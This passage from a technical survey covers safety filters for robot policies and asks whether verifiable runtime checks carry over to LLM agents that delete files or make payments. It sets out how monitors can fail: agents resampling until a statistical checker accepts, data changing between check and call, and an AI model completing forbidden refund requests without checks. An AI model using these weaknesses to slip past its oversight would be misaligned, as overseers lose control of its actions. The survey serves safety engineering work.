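| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA reduced the collision rate to 8.8%, about a third of AEGIS's 27.0%, but its safe success rate was no higher. In 39% of episodes, the VLPSA robot avoided all collisions but didn't finish the task, compared with 19% for AEGIS. Some of these failures happened because the filter prevented the arm from touching the object the policy was trying to pick up.

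The row without the held object shows how much the third assumption in the chain matters. If a filter protects every part of the arm but ignores the milk carton in the gripper, the carton can still hit things.

The full guarantee holds only if the obstacle map is at least as large as the real obstacles, the held object stays fixed in the gripper, and the object starts out clear of everything else. The last condition usually fails when the gripper picks up the object, because the object is touching the table. The object then starts outside the safe set, and the barrier condition pushes it towards the set. *VLPSA* attributes the remaining collisions to unseen obstacles, objects that slipped in the gripper, and errors in how the simulator handles contact.

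Some steps that make the system practical can also hide hazards. The software has to remove the arm from the obstacle map, so it discards every depth measurement within a few centimetres of the arm. A person's hand that got that close unnoticed could disappear from the map. The software also clears the areas around objects the robot has to pick up or place something in. If the detector draws one of these areas too large, the filter may ignore a real obstacle next to the target.

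### Late answers and imprecise motion

Even with a perfect map, the robot has to react in time. In *VLPSA*, updating a map with 1 cm cells throughout the workspace took 262 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 42 cm. The method instead uses 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells near the task, which reduced the update time to 8.5 milliseconds and the hand's travel to 1.4 cm. On the real robot, the barrier function updates 40 times a second, so a hand at the same speed moves 4 cm between updates.

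The filter by Park and colleagues takes an average of 49.3 milliseconds per step, and the robot receives a command every 50 milliseconds. A proof needs a limit on the longest computation time, not the average. The average is so close to the deadline that some steps will probably miss it, even on the workstation they used, which has two large graphics cards.

Agarwal reports that 99% of the barrier computations finish within 2.2 milliseconds, which leaves plenty of time. But the arm also has to wait 177 milliseconds for each new action chunk. A stored failsafe trajectory would cover such delays.

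Tracking errors are harder to handle when the filter controls only the gripper. An arm with seven joints can hold its gripper still while its elbow moves. Park et al. and Agarwal both change the gripper's command and leave the joints to a separate controller, so their filters can't predict exactly how the rest of the arm will move. *VLPSA* filters the joint velocities directly, but its guarantee still holds only if the motors follow those velocities closely.

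A designer can allow for tracking errors by adding clearance. If the gripper can be up to 5 cm from its commanded position, as in the real-arm test of CS-Pi, the filter must keep 5 cm of extra space on each side. The gripper could then pass only through gaps at least 10 cm wider than itself, which would rule out many ordinary tasks on a cluttered table.

### What a clean test record shows

Huang and colleagues ran 20 filtered trials per condition without a collision, and PACS had no violations in 30 trials of each task. If the true violation rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ trials without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ for which this probability is 5%:

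$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 trials, $0.05^{1/20} = 0.861$, so the limit is 13.9%. For 30 trials, $0.05^{1/30} = 0.905$, so it is 9.5%. The limit is roughly $3/n$:

| Trials without a violation | Highest violation rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a collision rate of 0.1% per reach may be too high, because a household robot that reaches for objects 200 times a day would have a collision every five days on average. Observed violations raise the upper limit on the true rate. Agarwal's three contacts in 16 episodes, for example, are compatible with a true rate of up to about 42%.

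The calculation also requires the test trials to resemble the robot's later use. Twenty trials with an opaque bottle provide little evidence about a drinking glass, which depth cameras often measure poorly. Large simulated benchmarks contain less information than their size suggests, because episodes in the same scene tend to have similar results. Agarwal therefore averages the results of the 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes by scene before testing for significance, which leaves 32 independent values.

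Unlike a set of trials, a theorem covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those that nobody tested. The PACS proof covers all hand movements below the speed bound, including rare ones about which its 30 trials provide little evidence. The trials are still useful because they can expose a wrong assumption, but testing the assumptions directly may often take less work. For example, a developer could check a hand detector on 3,000 varied images without moving a robot.

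### What the industrial standards require

Standards for industrial robots already deal with many of these assumptions. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2016) set requirements for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The new edition of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), which covers complete robot applications, incorporates most of them. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can be collaborative. For example, a gentle arm is still dangerous if it is holding a knife.

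According to IBF Solutions, the standard covers three forms of collaboration: a person guiding the robot by hand, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Separation monitoring requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 calculates the necessary distance as

$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ allows for a body part that reaches into the protected area before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

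In an earlier example, a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s needed 0.1 seconds and 2.5 cm to stop, so with instant and perfect sensing it could keep moving until a hand was about 19 cm away. Suppose sensing and computing take another 0.1 seconds, and the position errors are 5 cm for the person and 1 cm for the robot. The person can now move 32 cm before the robot stops, the robot moves 5 cm before braking and 2.5 cm while braking, and the errors add 6 cm. The required distance is therefore 45.5 cm plus $C$.

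The formula accounts for motion, tracking and timing, but it assumes that the sensor detects the person. It also depends on the speed assumed for the person. ISO 13855 (ISO, 2010), the standard on approach speeds that ISO 10218-2 cites, covers walking and arm movements but not running, jumping or falling. If someone stumbles and a hand moves towards the gripper at 3 m/s from 19 cm away, the two meet after about 0.06 seconds, while the gripper is still moving at about 0.2 m/s.

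The designer can check whether the separation is sufficient by using COVR's protocol *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) to measure the distance left between the arm and a test object after a full stop. That distance must be large enough to cover the person's movement, the measurement error and the intrusion distance.

Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or hit. Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* explains that the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are meant to avoid pain. Like the energy limits in PACS, the specification distinguishes between transient contact, which leaves the body part free to move away, and quasi-static contact, which clamps it. In the 2025 edition, the annex on separation distances is binding, while the annex with the contact limits is only guidance. However,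 the main text also sets requirements for force limiting and for verifying the limits.

The standard doesn't apply to consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, healthcare, or aids for people with physical impairments. This excludes household robots and robots that feed patients, as in one of the PACS experiments. Designers of such robots can still use its limits, but meeting them doesn't make the robots compliant with the standard.

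ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), which covers the robot itself, and ISO 10218-2 both set requirements for safety functions, such as monitoring the speed or stopping the arm. Neither standard mentions machine learning in its clause headings. In principle, a factory could probably use a VLA to choose the motions as long as separate safety functions keep the speed, distance and force within their limits. A generative policy and a safety filter divide the work in the same way.

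The filter then becomes a safety function, as does any perception software it relies on. ISO 10218-2 cites ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. For the weakest class of industrial robots, the required grade is usually b, according to IBF Solutions. That grade means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without such a failure.

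Engineers normally calculate failure rates from the known reliability of each component and how the system detects faults. No comparable figures exist for a vision-language model that has to name the right obstacle in an unfamiliar kitchen. In Agarwal's test, the model named the wrong obstacle in about 1% of episodes.

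## Whether verifiable checks carry over to other learned agents

The robot filters with formal guarantees all use a small component that engineers can verify to limit a large one that they cannot. This design is decades older than generative robot policies, and the large component can be any program, or even a person. Whether the design also works for a language model that manages files or pays invoices depends on what the small component can measure and predict, and on what it can do instead when it refuses an action.

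### A slow program behind a fast one

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program and want to use a faster one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct however bad the fast program is.

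A controller is harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether a single command is the right one. Sha therefore checks only whether the command would leave the system in a state from which a simple, verified controller can keep it stable. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi designed this approach, called the Simplex architecture, for factories whose managers refused software upgrades because an error could stop production (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995).

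The usual protection, running several computers and taking a majority vote, did not make upgrades easier. If a minority of the computers ran the new version, the old version outvoted it, and if a majority ran it, any faulty output it produced won the vote. Under Simplex, the new version may control the plant as long as the plant avoids "mishap states", in which damage or injury occurs. Sha and colleagues invited the audience at a demonstration to insert bugs into the software that balanced an inverted pendulum, and they report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

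They explicitly assume that the plant's state is observable and controllable. A plant that isn't safe when it fails also needs a separate safety controller, and all the new software's outputs must pass through it. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its main flight controller is new and complex, and it should keep the aircraft within the region where a second controller, based on the older Boeing 747's, can stabilize it.

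### Pulling up before the ground

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe a May 2016 flight in which a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The plane dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

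The system predicts the path of this recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when the path, with a buffer, would meet the terrain. Among its main requirements, doing no harm comes first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system must not take over during aerial refuelling, when a subsystem it relies on has failed, or during landing, which would be impossible if the system always kept the aircraft away from the ground.

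The developers also had to decide how long the system should wait before taking over. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot indicated that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

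A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback may be a circle it can keep flying safely. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't hold if the real vehicle differs significantly from the model. They also intend runtime assurance to supplement an engineer's confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

### Four conditions for a check

These examples suggest four conditions under which a check can bound what a learned agent does:

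- **Measurement:** the check can observe the part of the state that matters.
- **Prediction:** it can compute a set that contains every relevant consequence of an action.
- **Specification:** someone can write down the forbidden outcome precisely.
- **Fallback:** a safe alternative is available at every moment.

A robot arm near a person's hand comes close to meeting all four conditions. PACS, the filter that brakes along the planned path, uses sensors to locate the hand, assumes a top speed for prediction, applies a precise rule about contact, and stops the arm as its fallback. Measurement is probably the weakest of these.

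The guarantee should also hold for any agent. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can fail when the check is statistical and the agent may try again. As with the calibrated filters for learned constraints, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance grows with every attempt. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, that chance is 40% after ten unsafe proposals and 92% after 50. A robot policy runs this risk if it resamples action chunks until a learned checker accepts one.

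The remedy is to fix a set of allowed actions without relying on the agent's proposals, and to bound the probability that the set contains any unsafe action at all. Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible agent, the probability of executing an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the set contains one. If this is at most $\alpha_t$ at step $t$, and the analysis behind the fallback fails with probability at most $\eta$, then over $T$ steps

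$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t + \eta$$

The agent must be unable to bypass the check. With $\alpha_t = 10^{-5}$ and a negligible $\eta$, the bound for 1,000 steps is 1%. A fixed rule applied to a known state has $\alpha_t = 0$, so retrying adds no risk. Any remaining statistical risk comes from measuring the state.

### An agent that deletes files and makes payments

A software agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to programs that read a database, delete a file or send money. Measurement is often easier for a software agent than for a robot in a kitchen, because a check can read a bank balance exactly. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims.

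However, some facts aren't in any database. Suppose a thief has stolen a customer's password and types the same request for a payment that the customer might type. Wan and colleagues prove that when two situations call for different decisions,

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

Here $\alpha$ is the risk of allowing an unsafe action, $\beta$ is the permitted chance of failing to allow the useful action, and $\delta$ measures how well the observations separate the two situations, with 0 meaning not at all. If the requests look identical and the check may allow at most 1% of thefts, it can approve at most 1% of the customer's genuine payments. Another measurement, such as a call to the customer's phone, could raise this limit, but a better rule could not.

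The effects of an action are harder to predict for a software agent than for the robot, where the hand's top speed limits what can happen before the arm stops. A check can predict the immediate effect of deleting a file exactly, but later effects can appear at any time. For example, the payroll program may need that file at the end of the month. A check that assumed someone might need any file would forbid every deletion.

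More ambitious rules are harder to specify. For example, "delete nothing that anyone still needs" is harder to write down than "delete nothing outside this folder". Rules about single actions can also miss their combined effect. A limit of $100 per payment permits a hundred payments of $90, totaling $9,000, so the rule has to cover the whole sequence. The tools themselves may offer no protection. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some accept any well-formed call, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking without getting an error.

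The biggest difference is the fallback. Refusing an agent's call leaves the data unchanged, much as braking leaves a robot arm where it is, but the unchanged state may not be safe. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and the filter then refuses the replacement booking, the customer is stranded. If an agent fails to pay an insurance premium, the cover may lapse weeks later.

Undoing an action is sometimes an alternative. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes actions that can be reversed, such as clearing a draft, from those that can only be compensated for, such as sending a correction after a wrong notification, and those that are irreversible, such as a completed financial settlement. In *CoAgent* (2026), the tool saves a copy of a database before an agent deletes it, because the data could not be reconstructed afterwards. *CoAgent* treats payments and external email as unrecoverable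 and holds them back until the agents ahead in the queue have committed their work.

Even a saved copy isn't always a safe fallback. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that restoring an old version of a file can erase a colleague's later work, and that people may remember a public message after it is deleted. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) included a way to roll anything back, and fewer still included a way to undo effects outside the system.

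A software check usually has more time than a robot filter. A payment can often wait minutes, while a robot filter may have a millisecond. But a robot filter that lets through a slightly risky movement may still be able to brake at the next check, whereas a wrongly approved payment is complete in one step.

### Formal rules for tool calls

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforces rules about the order of tool calls. For example, a shop's agent may read an order only after the order's owner has logged in. In simplified form, the rule is

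$$\forall t:\ \text{read}_t(o) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t' < t:\ \text{login}_{t'}(u) \,\wedge\, \text{owner}(o) = u$$

When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C looks up the relevant facts, such as who owns the order. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls and uses a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, to check whether the record could still satisfy every rule. If so, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another, up to a limit.

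Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the record compliant. The proof is short because the program releases a call only after the solver has verified it. They assume that no other process changes the data, so someone who edits an order between the check and the call can invalidate the result. Similarly, an obstacle that moves after the camera has located it can invalidate a robot's safety check.

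The guarantee is weaker for rules about the future. For example, a rule may require the agent to close every file it opens. The solver allows the agent to open a file because closing it later would satisfy the rule, but the model may try to finish without closing it. Agent-C then ends the run with an error, and the theorem about complete runs doesn't apply because it covers only runs that end normally. The check ensures that some sequence of later actions would satisfy the rule, but the agent may be unable to take those actions or may not take them.

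Kamath and colleagues tested the system on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in simulated customer service. Their "utility" counts runs that completed the task within the rules, so it corresponds to the safe success rate.

| Tasks and model | Within the rules, no checks | Safe success, no checks | Safe success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
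| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, every run stayed within the rules. In 17 further retail tasks, the simulated user tried to get something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request in 29% of runs without checks and in none with them.

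The weakest model in the table gained the most. The two stronger models gained between one and five tasks, which could be chance, but a large loss is unlikely. The barrier filter did much worse with π0.5 and ordinary demonstrations, where the robot finished one sponge trial in 20. One likely reason is that a blocked tool call leaves the agent in the same situation, while a corrected robot has moved somewhere unfamiliar. Agent-C also lets the model choose the replacement. The checks increased the average time for ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

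*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses what the agent should do after a refusal. The agent first writes a plan as a small program with branches. A verifier then checks that each call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the rules. In one example, the plan cancels a booking without checking whether the passenger has already flown, and the verifier rejects it before any tool runs. Because the model may depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each call during execution. If the monitor blocks a call, the model can see from the plan which steps remain.

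On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria's agents never broke the formal rules, while the alternatives complied in at most 93% of cases. Their average task success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. This supports the view that an agent needs both a barrier against breaking the rules and a way to continue when it is blocked.

A perfect score against formal rules doesn't show that the rules express the company's policy. He et al. have a language model draft the rules, then compare them by hand with the policy, clause by clause. *Tether* (2026) adds a proof that a set of rules maintains a stated property, such as keeping secret data away from the agent, over action sequences of any length. A language model writes the proof and the proof checker Lean verifies it, so nobody has to trust the model, though someone still has to choose the right property.

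### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to AI systems in general. Their scheme has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate them.

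Soteria has the same three parts on a small scale. Its world model consists of statements about what each tool requires and returns, and its specification is a company's policy. The open question is how far the world model and the specification can grow before they fail.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that formal proofs need complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. Even with such rules, Dickson doubts that software could get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. A reply beneath the essay accepts most of his specific points but expects the situation to change as adversaries become more powerful and AI becomes better at mathematics. Tether's machine-written proofs support the expectation about AI's mathematical ability. But Dickson's objection is mainly about the rules and the data, which better proofs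 do not improve.

A stronger reply is that a guarantee doesn't always need a complete model. The bound on a hand's speed works without a theory of muscles, and the 2024 proposal says that the necessary detail depends on the specification. This answers Dickson for narrow rules about contact or refunds, but not for broad ones. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, one critic asks how anyone could soundly overestimate human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. An email's persuasive effect has no limit comparable to a hand's top speed, and a check based on a model that allowed for every possible reaction would block every email.

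Accepting a probability instead of a proof may not help much. Showing that a new biological device is even 50% likely to be harmless might require a model almost as detailed as the one needed for near certainty.

Runtime monitoring still has a purpose when there is a formal guarantee, because every guarantee here is conditional. Another objection in the same discussion, that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real, overlooks this. The F-16's collision avoidance system monitors its own subsystems, and Soteria stops the run if a tool returns something that its description rules out. In both cases, monitoring tests an assumption of the proof. This helps only if the system can do something safe when the assumption fails, and stopping may not be safe for an agent halfway through a series of payments.

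A more sympathetic participant agrees that much of the proposal is far from ready but wants to keep the part about securing software. Securing software fits the four conditions comparatively well. A program's code is available in full, its programming language has exact rules, and engineers can state many security properties precisely. They can also finish the proof before anyone runs the program, and keep using the old version if the proof fails.
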